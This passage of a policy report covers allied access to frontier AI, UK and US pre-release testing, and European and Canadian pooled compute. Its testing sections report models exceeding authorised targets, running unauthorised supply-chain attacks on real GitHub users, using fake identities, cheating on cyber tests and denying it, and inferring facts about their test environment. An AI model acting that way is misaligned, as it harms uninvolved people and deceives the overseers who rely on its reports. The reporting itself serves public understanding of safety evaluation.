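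The European Commission responded by asking for access while planning to depend on it less. In Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026), spokesperson Thomas Regnier said the Commission wanted to step up talks with Anthropic about Mythos and could use OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber in the meantime. He added that European legislation was "not up for negotiation". Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, called the cutoff a "wake-up call". She wanted Europe to avoid "risky dependencies" on a single supplier or country, according to Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026).

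The UAE asked for a role in setting the controls. Omran Sharaf, its assistant foreign minister for advanced science and technology, said trusted partners should help decide how to control such models and should apply similar standards, "rather than having something that gets imposed". This is a reasonable request from a country about to host American chips. It would also benefit Washington, because a partner that applies the same checks to its own users is less likely to become a way around them.

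Joining American supply-chain efforts did not protect allies from the restrictions. Pax Silica is a US-led group of 24 governments that cooperates on AI supply chains and critical minerals. The EU and several European governments joined in late June, while Washington was still limiting their access to the most powerful models. According to Axios, the Trump administration increasingly judges allies by how much they help the United States win the AI race. Membership may therefore be a condition of close partnership. An executive at Cohere, a Canadian AI company, said governments would work with American technology where they could and "build around what we can't".

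Kerry, who was acting commerce secretary when Edward Snowden revealed American surveillance programmes in 2013, expects the loss of trust to outlast the order. The American government later published more about its surveillance and added safeguards for foreigners, yet Europe's highest court still struck down two agreements on transferring data to the United States. The comparison probably exaggerates the damage from an 18-day order, but it suggests that confidence in a service is harder to restore than access. Countries had also begun seeking independence before the order. Kerry counts about 46 countries putting public money into about 135 national AI projects.

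Cooperation between security specialists held up better. The German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* finds that European and American experts still trusted each other after years of joint operations, although leading figures thought the order had weakened their common defence. It also cites reports that the best Chinese models can do most of what Fable 5 does. Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, told Axios that Chinese models would be an attractive backup for some uses, particularly if their weights were public. An ally could keep using a model with public weights whatever Washington or Beijing decided, but no developer would be watching for misuse.

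## Giving unreleased American models to British government testers

Until September 2026, testers at Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) had closer access to unreleased American models than almost any other foreigners. The British government set up AISI in 2023 to examine advanced models for dangerous abilities. Most of the strongest models come from American companies, which let AISI test them before release under voluntary agreements, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. In September the White House asked two of those companies to delay AISI's access, and in October it reportedly reversed its position.

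### What AISI receives

Published accounts of AISI's tests describe access to models but do not mention copies of the weights. AISI therefore probably uses the models remotely and has no weights for anyone to steal.

AISI can still do more with a model than a customer can, because it sometimes runs models without their classifiers, the filters that block dangerous requests. In one test of GPT-5.6 Sol, AISI disabled the cyber classifiers, which OpenAI says was done "to measure underlying capability". Testing with the filters on would have shown whether they worked, but not what the model could do for someone who got past them.

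How early AISI gets a model seems to vary. It tested Fable 5 in the weeks before release. According to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), AISI published findings on the earlier Claude Mythos Preview six days after Anthropic announced it, and no other government body outside the United States had access for safety testing. In October 2024, AISI said it concentrated on systems likely to match or surpass the best existing ones.

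AISI publishes findings on its website, and developers include some of them in system cards, documents that describe a new model's tests and risks. It is less clear how much say developers have over what AISI publishes. The British government has sometimes refused to say which models AISI is testing. In January 2026, a parliamentary question asked whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had given AISI the same early access that Google DeepMind had given it to Gemini 3. The minister, Kanishka Narayan, replied that the government did not give a "running commentary", according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

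### The American testing centre

CAISI, the Commerce Department centre that examined Fable 5's safeguards in June, does similar work for the US government. In May 2026 it signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Geo News' *Microsoft, Google and xAI to give US government early access* reports that it had signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in 2024, when it was called the US AI Safety Institute. CAISI has since renegotiated the 2024 agreements to fit the Trump administration's priorities.

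| | AISI | CAISI |
|---|---|---|
| Government funding | £360 million in total backing | About $10 million for 2026 |
| Basis for access | Voluntary agreements | Voluntary agreements |
| Safeguards | Sometimes off during tests | Developers frequently reduce or remove them |
| Other agencies | Works with the National Cyber Security Centre | Testers from across government may take part |

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), CAISI's parent agency, announced the May agreements in *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. The announcement says CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models that were still unreleased. It doesn't list the models or results, so the number is evidence of regular access but not of thorough testing.

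The agreements also allow testing in classified environments, which normally have no connection to the public internet. CAISI may therefore sometimes need a copy of the weights on an approved government system, although NIST doesn't mention such copies.

The two institutes agreed in April 2024 to test models jointly and share access to them. They published joint evaluations of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 later that year. In 2026 they also tested Kimi K3, the Chinese model at the centre of the dispute over chips in Thailand. According to AISI, they found it weaker at hacking than the leading closed American models.

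### Claude Mythos Preview on a simulated network

In April 2026, AISI tested Mythos Preview on The Last Ones, a simulated company network that an attacker takes over in 32 steps. AISI estimates that the attack would take humans 20 hours. The model had ten attempts, each limited to 100 million tokens (the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes). It finished the attack three times and completed an average of 22 steps per attempt. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

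Mythos Preview also succeeded 73 percent of the time on separate expert-level hacking exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. But the simulated company had no active defenders, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended business networks once it had access to them, but could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

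The model failed on a second simulation, an industrial control system called Cooling Tower, because it got stuck in the ordinary computer network around the control system. In May, a newer version became the first model to solve Cooling Tower, succeeding in three of ten attempts, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*. Ten attempts are too few for a reliable success rate, but they show that the model can carry out the attack.

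### GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol

OpenAI describes GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, as "better aligned" than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In OpenAI's own tests, Sol went beyond its authorised target 48 percent of the time and Astra never did, according to Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*.

However, AISI reported on 28 September that, in simulations, Astra carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models did. These attacks corrupt software that other people install. The Next Web put the figures at 29.2 percent of runs for Astra and 6.3 percent for Sol, with OpenAI's cyber classifiers switched off.

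Both sets of results can be right, because a model may respect limits in one kind of task and ignore them in another. But the disagreement shows why outside testing is useful. Socket notes that OpenAI's launch announcement left out the independent findings, although the accompanying system card described them. Someone who read only the announcement would have missed the supply-chain attacks, Astra's fake identities and the other behaviour outside testers had seen.

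On 1 December, AISI published a harder test, Zero Energy, which simulates a company network with stronger defences and no planted route for an attacker. GPT-6 Astra and the newer GPT-6.2 Astra took control of their target in every completed run, while Sol failed every time. The median run cost $168 and took 15.4 hours for GPT-6.2 Astra, compared with $429 and 42.6 hours for GPT-6 Astra.

Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) gives reasons for caution about the results. AISI had disabled the models' safeguards and some of the network's protections, nobody was on duty to respond to the attack, and a configuration error gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that AISI still regards the results as "a floor, not a ceiling". AISI had spent five months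 building the simulation, and a model solved it on first use.

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre responded by telling organisations to revisit their risk assessments. Defenders who had never used either model could act on that advice, so AISI's access also benefited organisations outside the institute.

### A test that affected real people

Testing a model without its safeguards can cause harm even if the testers mean well. Between late July and late September 2026, AISI disclosed that AI agents in one of its cyber tests had taken sustained action against real people and organisations. AISI had told the agents which simulated networks to attack, but had also given them live internet access so they could download tools. OpenAI says AISI identified 19 events, two involving GPT-5.6 Sol. The others involved another developer's models. AISI later published an analysis of why Anthropic's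 Mythos 5 had pursued an unauthorised supply-chain attack.

Some of the activity took place on GitHub, an American site where programmers store and share software. AISI told GitHub about the activity before publishing its report, helped it remove what the agents had left behind, and worked with it to notify affected users. AISI said it planned to have METR, an American organisation that evaluates AI models, independently review the incident. In October, AISI described security changes to its testing and the work that remained.

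AISI had some warning that isolated test systems could reveal more than intended. In an experiment it described in April, an AI agent inside one of its test environments worked out that it was at AISI, who one of the people running the system was, and when the institute had done some of its research. A foreign spy could use similar information to find out which unreleased models AISI was testing.

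None of these incidents involved stolen weights. The more immediate danger is that an intruder could take over an AISI account and use a model with no filters until someone noticed and the developer closed the account.

### How AISI lost and regained access

Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026 for approved partners only. It did not give the model to AISI, although comparable American organisations had access, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. The Financial Times called this the first time a developer had kept a major model from AISI before launch. Anthropic gave no explanation. It did give the older Mythos 5 to ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency.

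AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, wrote about the matter to Liam Byrne, chair of the House of Commons Business and Trade Committee. According to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, he said Anthropic had made clear that "no organisations outside of the US had access to the model". He added that AISI had tested GPT-6 Astra before its release. In a passage quoted by Mint, he said AISI's relationships let it test models that represented "industry-wide capability jumps". The letter was reassuring about AISI's overall position but did not explain why Anthropic had left AISI out.

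Later that month, Politico reported what seemed to be the explanation: the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI until US authorities had tested them. Business Standard reports that a British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg. The news came as Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna.

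A senior American official told Politico that "this has been our policy with every new frontier model that comes out". AISI's recent record is hard to reconcile with that statement. AISI had tested GPT-6 Astra before release, and a minister told the House of Lords in June that AISI had been among "only a handful of organisations" with early access to both Mythos and Fable, according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The official may have meant only that American testers go first, in which case AISI could still test a model before release if the American review finished in time.

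On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had reversed the request. The administration, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately respond when Reuters asked about it, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). Narayan, by then Britain's AI minister, confirmed the reversal the next day. He announced that Britain had worked with the US government to retain AISI's access to the most powerful models before release, and said a recent summit with King Charles III had helped secure the agreement.

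Narayan also confirmed that AISI was testing Google's Gemini 4 Argon. He had refused to discuss models in January, so this was more open, but it didn't prove that the reversal had taken effect, because the reported request concerned OpenAI and Anthropic. AISI's December results are better evidence for OpenAI because they included GPT-6.2 Astra with its safeguards off, though they don't show how long before release AISI's access began. The evidence for Anthropic is weaker still, since AISI's posts up to 26 October include no evaluation of Mythos 5.1 or Opus 5.5.

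Even Narayan was cautious about how long the arrangement would last. He said a country that relied on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*.

### Whether American systems should come first

The White House wanted time to secure American systems before sharing the models with partners. This is a serious argument when a model can find unknown flaws in widely used software. Each extra group with early access gives spies more accounts to target, and AISI's accounts may lack the usual filters. The GitHub incident gives American officials a specific reason to ask how AISI runs its tests. But Anthropic and OpenAI have also disclosed cases of their own agents misbehaving, so keeping the models in the United States would not remove this danger.

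Britain has the same reason to want early access. Two British government pilots have used frontier models to find more than 1,000 potential vulnerabilities. British hospitals and ministries use much of the same software as American ones, so if the United States fixes a flaw first, the published fix may show attackers where to look in British systems that still have it. The two governments would often be safer if they prepared their fixes together.

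A short American review would do Britain little harm, but a long one could mean that AISI starts work only after a model's release, when attackers may already be using it. The accounts of the White House request mention no time limit, and CAISI has much less money than AISI, so an American-first rule might make the better-funded testers wait for the less-funded ones. A fixed review period, after which the developer could share the model with AISI, would meet most of the American concern without letting Washington block access indefinitely.

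British officials defended AISI's access on the grounds that AI risks "do not stop at national borders". Recent events support this. AI-assisted attacks have targeted the Canadian government, the European Commission and a British government department, and an OpenAI model gained unauthorised access to files on an Australian government website. However, this is a stronger argument for governments to share findings than to share models, since CAISI could in principle do the testing and send Britain the results.

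That would leave Britain dependent on what the US government chose to tell it. Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) reports that the Trump administration has declined to publish its AI security framework, and that groups from both the left and the right have asked for its release. With its own access, AISI can check American claims and run tests that other evaluators may not have thought of. This access also doesn't strengthen a competitor, which is the risk described in the race models, because AISI isn't building a rival model.

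The dispute has added to calls for Britain to depend less on American goodwill. Oxford Martin School's *Oxford researchers warn Parliament that the UK cannot rely on access* cites the June export order as an example of how quickly a foreign decision can change what is available. The government is putting £1.6 billion into British AI companies and hardware, which might eventually improve Britain's position but will not give AISI American models to test soon.

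### Whether AISI can afford to publish bad news

An institute that needs a company's permission to test its next model has a reason to soften its criticism of the current one. AISI's early record is consistent with this concern. By the time of Raconteur's *Inside the UK's AI Security Institute*, it had tested 22 models whose names it withheld, but had published only two detailed evaluations. Testers had found more than 62,000 harmful behaviours, and every model was vulnerable to jailbreaks. Customers could learn that safeguards were generally weak, but not which products had the weakest ones.

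AISI has since become much more willing to name models. In July 2026 it reported that all five frontier models it tested for cheating on cyber tasks had cheated, and that most would not admit it when asked (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*). It published the Astra supply-chain findings on 28 September, while the White House request was apparently still in force and AISI had most reason to please OpenAI. It also disclosed its own failed test, which could have given developers a reason to stop sharing.

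This is good evidence that voluntary access does not silence AISI, but outsiders can see only what it publishes. Some bad news also harms a developer less than it seems to, since a finding that a model is extraordinarily good at hacking may alarm governments but impress customers. Reports of cheating and unauthorised attacks are a better test of independence because they contradict what developers want buyers to believe, and AISI has published both.

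The British government has been more guarded than its testers. Ministers never confirmed that AISI had lost access beyond Mythos 5.1, and officials played down the White House request. Parliament also had trouble getting answers. In *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, a letter of 7 September, Byrne (2026) complained that AISI had taken almost two months to respond to his committee's request for a meeting, then offered a date when members were away. This may have been poor administration rather than secrecy. Still, Parliament is one of the few bodies that could ask AISI in private about what it has decided not to publish. AISI could answer candidly with less risk if it had a legal right of access to models.

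### Reporting incidents to other countries

Pre-release testing cannot catch every problem, so governments also need to hear about those that appear after release. On 9 October 2026, President Trump's new AI task force said developers must report security incidents involving their models. Reuters saw this as a possible shift for a president who had repeatedly dismissed binding safety requirements. Its account does not cover deadlines, penalties or whether the US government would share the reports with allies. If American officials had no duty to share them, a British hospital could remain exposed to a problem those officials already knew about.

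AISI has other ways to exchange findings. It signed an agreement with Australia's AI Safety Institute in May 2026 to share research, issued a joint statement with Germany in June, and belongs to an international network of testing bodies that met in Seoul in July. These arrangements can spread better testing methods even when a partner has no access to the model, but they don't oblige developers to report anything.

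A French-led declaration in November 2026 was meant to bring companies and governments into one system. Its endorsers included the governments of Canada, Japan, Norway, the Netherlands and Bahrain, as well as Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and the Canadian developer Cohere, according to Global News. They promised more information sharing and "early warning systems" for serious cyber incidents and failures to control AI. They also agreed to work on a public collection of non-sensitive risk assessments in a standard format, which would let outsiders compare different companies' models.

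The declaration is not binding. Florian Martin-Bariteau, a law and technology specialist at the University of Ottawa, told Global News that he had nothing against its contents but that it would never work without regulators to follow it up. A company that hides an incident breaks a public promise and may hurt its reputation if anyone finds out, but the declaration imposes no penalty.

Global News does not name the United States or Britain among the early signatories, though its list is incomplete. If the United States does not sign, American companies could face conflicting expectations. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to help warn other countries about serious incidents, but the White House may want to examine those incidents first, as it did with the models in September.

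## Pooled public compute in Europe and Canada

AISI can examine American models only while American companies and the White House allow it, but a country that owns a public supercomputer can keep using it during a dispute. The European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC) buys supercomputers with money from the European Union (EU) and participating countries, then gives researchers and companies time on them. Canada joined in October 2026. The members share compute, while users keep the models they train.

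### Who pays and who gets time

EuroHPC's main rules are in a 2021 regulation, available on EUR-Lex, the EU's law database. The Council of the European Union amended it in January 2026 through *Council Regulation (EU) 2026/150*. The EU contributes up to €4.12 billion if the participating countries together contribute at least as much. Clubic reports a total budget of €8.2 billion, about double the EU's maximum contribution.

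| Type of machine | Owner | Most the EU pays | The EU's share of time |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-end supercomputer | EuroHPC | 50% of purchase and running costs | Up to 50% |
| Mid-range supercomputer | EuroHPC and the host country or countries | 35% of purchase and running costs | Up to 35% |
| Industrial-grade supercomputer | EuroHPC, alone or with private partners | 35% of the purchase | Up to 35% |
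| AI gigafactory (planned) | EuroHPC owns the part the EU pays for, and a private-led consortium most of the rest | 17% of the computing equipment | In proportion to what it pays |

The host country, or the group of countries that paid the rest of the cost, gets the remaining time on a public supercomputer. EuroHPC's own supercomputers must be in an EU member state. The site that runs each one signs an agreement under EU law, and the EU's Court of Justice settles disputes. These terms are much clearer than those published for Abu Dhabi.

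Users can apply for the EU's share of computing time if they are in an EU country or a country associated with the EU's Horizon Europe research programme or its Digital Europe programme. Public bodies, publicly funded research projects and small companies working on their own innovations pay nothing. Reviewers assess the proposals. Other commercial users pay market prices and can have at most 20 percent of the EU's time.

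In return, the EU's open-science rules require users to share what they learn, though small companies doing private innovation are exempt. EuroHPC has also asked for a final report in its access calls. Each January, the site must submit an audit showing how users spent their hours, but it does not have to report what the users' models can do.

### What Canada joined

Canada became a participating state on 30 October 2026, at a summit in Montreal, according to OKdiario's *Es oficial* (2026). It was the 39th to join, after the 27 EU members and others including Norway, Switzerland, Britain, Israel and Turkey. BetaKit reports that Canadian researchers and businesses can now apply for time on JUPITER, a supercomputer in Jülich, Germany. The network also has 19 "AI factories", which combine supercomputers with technical help for researchers and small companies that want to build models.

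Membership may have changed less for Canadian users than the announcement suggested. Canada joined part of Horizon Europe in 2024 and pays €99.3 million over four years. The 2021 regulation already opened the EU's computing time on newer machines to users in associated countries, so Canadians may have been eligible for it before October. Canada now also sits on the governing board, but it has no vote on which gigafactories to build or on the terms of the EU's computing time at them. The EU holds half of those votes and its member states hold the rest.

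Canada is also building its own public AI supercomputer under a C$890 million programme, and expects to choose a lead organisation early in 2027. Its AI minister, Evan Solomon, told BetaKit that the machine could join the European network. This would probably require a new arrangement, because EuroHPC's seal for national machines is available only to EU member states.

Canadian users will also depend on the network that connects them to JUPITER. About 80 percent of Canada's internet traffic passes through the United States. Canada and the EU have taken the first steps towards a direct transatlantic cable, but until it exists, a Canadian team's data may well pass through American territory on the way to Germany.

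### One model from proposal to release

EuroLLM-9B, a language model released in December 2024, is an example of a EuroHPC project. Its developers included the Portuguese company Unbabel, Instituto Superior Técnico in Lisbon and the University of Edinburgh. To build an open model that covered all 24 official EU languages, they obtained computing time through EuroHPC's extreme-scale call, which is for projects that need a large part of a machine. Reviewers judge these proposals, and the governing board approves the winners. EuroHPC JU's *Documents* lists the board's approval of an eighth round in November 2026.

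The developers ran the training on 400 Nvidia H100 chips in MareNostrum 5, a supercomputer in Barcelona. The model has about 9 billion weights and was trained on about 4 trillion tokens. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per weight for each token, or about 2.2 × 10²³ operations for this model. If the chips ran at 40 percent of their peak 16-bit speed, the final run took about 150,000 chip-hours, or 16 days. The developers' allocation was probably larger, since they also needed time for tests and failed runs.

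The weights were on the Barcelona centre's machines during training. The developers then published them under a licence that allows commercial use and modification. They also released a technical report, the filter they used to select web text, and the synthetic data they used for fine-tuning. EuroHPC had no copy of the model to guard or recall, because its ownership rules cover the computers.

That is far more disclosure than most commercial developers offer, and anyone can check the results by running the model. But training EuroLLM-9B took less than a four-hundredth of the computing power at which the abandoned American control on weights would have covered a closed model. Publishing a model this small was an easy decision, so the project is weaker evidence of what EuroHPC users would do with a model whose abilities alarmed them.

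### Could JUPITER train a frontier model?

JUPITER is Europe's first exascale computer, meaning it can perform a billion billion operations per second. The EU and Germany invested €500 million in it, according to EUbusiness. EuroHPC JU's *EuroHPC supercomputers confirm Europe's strong position in global rankings* (2026) reports that it was still among the world's ten most powerful supercomputers in November 2026.

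That ranking is a poor guide to AI capacity, because it measures the high-precision arithmetic that scientists use for simulations. AI training uses lower-precision numbers, which the same chips process much faster. The ranking also omits many commercial clusters. A fairer comparison converts each site's chips into H100 equivalents. JUPITER has about 24,000 Nvidia GH200 chips, each roughly as fast as an H100 at AI training. The American company xAI said in 2025 that its Colossus cluster in Memphis had about 200,000 chips of the same generation.

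| Site | H100 equivalents | Time to perform 10²⁶ operations |
|---|---|---|
| JUPITER | 24,000 | 61 days |
| Colossus in 2025 | 200,000 | 7 days |
| A 1-gigawatt site with Blackwell chips | 1.25 million | 28 hours |

The times assume 8-bit arithmetic at 40 percent of peak speed, which is optimistic for a very large training run. The last row assumes about 500,000 chips, the number implied by the TrendForce power estimate in the discussion of Stargate UAE, and counts each Blackwell chip as 2.5 H100s.

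JUPITER could therefore train a model at the old American threshold in two months if it did nothing else. A project with all of the EU's share of the machine's time, but none of Germany's, would need at least four months. A model that took ten times as much computing would occupy the whole machine for about 20 months, leaving no time for climate scientists or other users. By then, a developer with a larger cluster could have trained several newer models.

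The EU made a similar assessment in its January regulation. It expects even the most advanced AI factories to produce mainly "middle-range" models, and says the next generation of frontier models will need at least three to four times as many advanced chips as the strongest AI factory has.

### The call for gigafactories

The planned AI gigafactories are meant to fill that gap. In July 2026, the European Commission opened a call for up to seven of them, and it closed the call on 12 November. The Brussels Times' *EU unveils €10b plan to build 'AI Gigafactories', seeks private investment boost* reports that 18 member states signed up to buy computing time jointly with EuroHPC. The Commission expects up to €10 billion from the EU and national governments, and at least €20 billion from private investors.

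ITPro's *Applications open for EU AI gigafactories* gives the required sizes for up to four smaller projects and up to three larger ones. A smaller project must begin with at least as many advanced chips as Europe's strongest AI factory has now, then triple that number. A larger project begins with up to twice as many chips as that factory and must reach at least four times as many. If the Commission means JUPITER when it refers to the strongest factory, the final minimum is about 72,000 chips for a smaller project and 96,000 for a larger one.

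Only the second phase would therefore reach the scale that the regulation describes as necessary for frontier models. Most of the public money also comes in that phase. The EU offers up to €1 billion across all seven projects in the first phase and €4 billion in the second. Stan (2026) reports in *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’ in a €30bn bid* that roughly €1 billion is actually committed, which matches the first-phase sum.

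The Commission expects to choose the winners early in 2027. Construction could begin that year, and operations should start within 18 months of the contracts. As of 23 November, EuroHPC had listed no board decision awarding a gigafactory. The first sites will probably open in 2028, and their minimum sizes are based on what Europe had in 2026.

Public users will also have only part of each site. If the EU pays the full 17 percent, its share of a 96,000-chip gigafactory will equal about 16,000 chips. National governments must at least match the EU's contribution, which brings the public share to at least about a third. The consortium controls most of the remaining computing time, although a public body must approve access agreements with foreign entities that raise security concerns.

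A European project could still train a large model by using most of the public computing time at one site. The regulation allows EuroHPC to give free time to open frontier models that it selects in a competition. The Commission has also launched a Frontier AI Grand Challenge, which will fund one project to train a frontier model, according to EuroHPC JU. Concentrating the money on one project makes a competitive model more likely but leaves less for the universities and small companies that EuroHPC usually supports.

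### LawZero and the Cohere merger

Canada and Germany have gone further than sharing machines by jointly funding a developer, LawZero. The Montreal non-profit, founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, wants to build an AI that understands and predicts the world without pursuing goals of its own. Mondaq (2026) reports that Canada will contribute up to C$150 million and Germany up to €100 million. The money will pay for staff, an office in Germany and LawZero's own computing infrastructure, which it will build with the Canadian companies Hypertec and 5C.

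A model without goals might be less likely to attack systems on its own, as agents did in AISI's failed test. It could still help someone who asked how to make a weapon, so LawZero's safety research doesn't remove the need to protect the model's weights or screen its users.

The two governments also support the merger of Cohere, Canada's leading developer of language models, with the German company Aleph Alpha. The companies signed the agreement in September 2026, and BetaKit describes the deal as effectively a takeover by Cohere. At the October summit, Canada announced that it would take a financial stake in Cohere, but BetaKit's report gives no amount. The merged company wants to offer governments and businesses an alternative to the large American suppliers.

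Neither Mondaq nor Clubic mentions terms in either deal on who holds the weights, or any duty on LawZero to publish its models or show its funders dangerous test results. If LawZero trains in Canada, the Canadian government will have legal power over the site. Germany will depend on whatever its funding agreement guarantees, because an office in Germany doesn't give the German government a copy of the model.

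Cohere and the company it is merging with both sell systems that customers can run on their own premises, which keeps customers' data away from foreign cloud companies. But each installation also gives the customer a copy of the weights, and a customer such as a bank or ministry may have weaker security than the developer.

Canada's stake in Cohere could increase or reduce disclosure. As an investor, the government may be able to ask for information that ordinary customers never see. But it also gains if Cohere's value rises, so it has less reason to publicise an embarrassing failure. Cohere's chief executive, Aidan Gomez, has proposed requiring developers to prove a model is safe before deploying it and to report failures publicly. A funding agreement could have required Cohere to do both.

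### Publication and dangerous weights

Governments that fund compute can improve disclosure simply by making publication a condition of the grant. EuroHPC also learns about projects early, because teams must describe what they want to build before they get computing time, whereas a company with its own chips can train a model without telling anyone. Reviewers could use the application to ask how the team will test for dangerous abilities and what it will do if it finds them.

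The regulation's access rules don't require them to ask. The rules also leave a gap in disclosure, since a small company can use free public compute for private innovation without disclosing the results. The exemption has a reasonable purpose, because a start-up that had to publish everything would have little to sell. But governments could require the company to share safety tests with a public body while letting it keep its weights and methods private.

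Open frontier models carry the opposite risk, that their weights will spread too widely. Under the January regulation, models trained with this scheme's free computing time "shall be made widely available" to European public authorities, scientists and businesses. The regulation does not specify a public download, but a file held by thousands of organisations is unlikely to stay private. The provision contains no exception for a model that turns out to be dangerous.

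A research team might therefore learn that its finished model is unusually good at finding software flaws, and still be required by its funders to release it widely. The general open-science rules are more flexible. Horizon Europe's principle for research data is "as open as possible, as closed as necessary", which gives a cautious researcher a reason to withhold something. A safer grant would always require the team to publish the test results, but would delay release of the weights until an outside body had reviewed them.

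The EU's AI Act provides a partial safeguard. It normally requires developers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations to assess serious risks and report serious incidents, even if they publish the weights. A training run using all of JUPITER could reach that threshold in about six days. EuroLLM-9B was far below it, but a model trained at a gigafactory would probably exceed it.

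### Security on shared machines

Weights are hard to guard on a supercomputer that serves many universities, and each new participating country adds accounts that someone could steal. In May 2020, intruders using stolen logins forced several European computing centres, including Jülich, to take machines offline. Those attacks did not involve frontier weights, and the centres have had years to improve their security.

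EuroHPC requires hosts to secure the machines and protect trade secrets, but its regulation sets no standard specifically for model weights, such as a RAND security level. All users in the same category receive the same security, except on industrial-grade machines, which must meet stricter requirements. A team with a sensitive language model may therefore need protection that its host has no reason to provide for a weather simulation.

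If someone had stolen EuroLLM-9B before its release, its developers would have lost little more than a head start, as with Alibaba's Qwen. Theft would matter far more to a publicly funded team that decided not to release a dangerous model, since the team's copy would remain on a system designed for sharing.

### Civilian use and what hosts can check

The 2021 regulation required that use of EuroHPC's machines "focus on civilian applications". The text in force since January 2026 omits those words. It still reserves most machines primarily for publicly funded research, public-sector applications and innovation by smaller companies, but none of these categories necessarily excludes military work. EuroHPC can also give direct access to projects that the EU considers essential for its security and defence.

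This change fits Europe's wider rearmament. A separate text, the Council of the European Union's *Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), amends the programmes that fund EuroHPC to encourage investment in defence. Military use is not necessarily misuse, and a government may have good reasons to use AI to defend its networks. But civilian members now have a weaker basis for objecting to another member's military projects.

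Even a strict civilian rule would be hard to enforce. The annual audits show who used a machine and for how long, not whether a biology model could help with weapons or a coding model could break into networks. Hosts could inspect users' data and programs, but that would intrude on confidential research and require experts in many fields. Hosts could more easily limit close checks to the few projects large enough to produce a powerful model. But checks on the host's machines don't cover what an army or criminal group does with a published model on its own chips.

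### How much independence pooling buys

Supporters of pooling argue that medium-sized countries can keep more options open by working together than by acting alone. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) makes this argument, and accepts that none of these countries can match the United States or China on its own. The June order on Anthropic's models strengthened the argument. If Washington cut off a model again, countries with their own chips could run an open-weight one instead, adapt it to their languages and keep their data within their borders.

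Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment agrees that sharing compute is one of the most obvious ways for such countries to cooperate, according to UA.News' *Canada to join EU supercomputer network*. But he says it does not yet end their dependence on the United States, where companies are building gigawatt-scale clusters. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Canada's AI Playbook* notes that the Canadian government has committed C$2 billion to compute, far less than the C$13 billion Meta plans to invest in one data centre in Alberta. It adds that compute a country owns will probably cost more than compute it rents from American companies.

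The chips are also American. JUPITER depends on Nvidia, and after a trade deal with the United States, the Commission signed letters of intent with Nvidia, AMD and Qualcomm to secure hardware for the gigafactories. As in Abu Dhabi, Washington's leverage comes mainly from future deliveries. The gigafactories would therefore be most exposed between their two phases, when they need many more chips to reach frontier scale.

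Pooling therefore protects countries better against losing access to a particular American model than against losing access to American hardware. It also gives them somewhere to test models independently and train capable ones for their own needs. To compete at the frontier, they would have to concentrate most of their public compute on very few models or combine machines in different countries, as Project Tapestry proposes.

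## Joint training in which no partner holds the whole model

Countries without a large enough supercomputer could train one model on machines in several places. The AI Alliance, a non-profit coalition of more than 200 organisations, is testing this in Project Tapestry, which it formally launched in Paris in May 2026. Each Tapestry partner receives a full copy of the shared model. Researchers have simulated a different design, which splits a model between partners so that none of them has a usable copy. Splitting the model could make the weights much harder to steal, but it makes the model harder to inspect and possibly harder to shut down.

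### Project Tapestry

Tapestry's partners plan to train a shared base model that each can adapt for its own country or industry. The AI Alliance calls the adapted versions "sovereign derivatives" and says the partners will fully own them. According to its *Project Tapestry*, partners can add data to a common collection but keep sensitive data on their own machines. They train on the sensitive data locally and send only the resulting weights to a central group, which merges them and returns an improved model.

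The table combines that page with a June announcement by the AI Alliance (2026).

| Participant | Part in the project |
|---|---|
| BharatGen, India's government-backed model developer | Trains at its Indian site and helps lead the work on distributed training |
| Monash University, Australia | Trained a model jointly with BharatGen |
| Vietnam's National Innovation Center and the company FPT | Support Vietnam's plan to contribute data and expertise |
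| Aitomatic, an AI company | Its chief executive, Christopher Nguyen, is Tapestry's chief architect |
| Flower Labs and Stony Brook University | Members of the consortium |
| OpenMined, Common Crawl and the GSMA | Joining for the second round of tests, in autumn 2026 |

Vietnam's commitment is still tentative. The AI Alliance's *Project Tapestry expands sovereign artificial intelligence network to Vietnam and India* (2026) reports only that talks with Vietnamese leaders "affirmed an intention" to work together on a national model. The page does not list how many chips or how much money each partner has promised.

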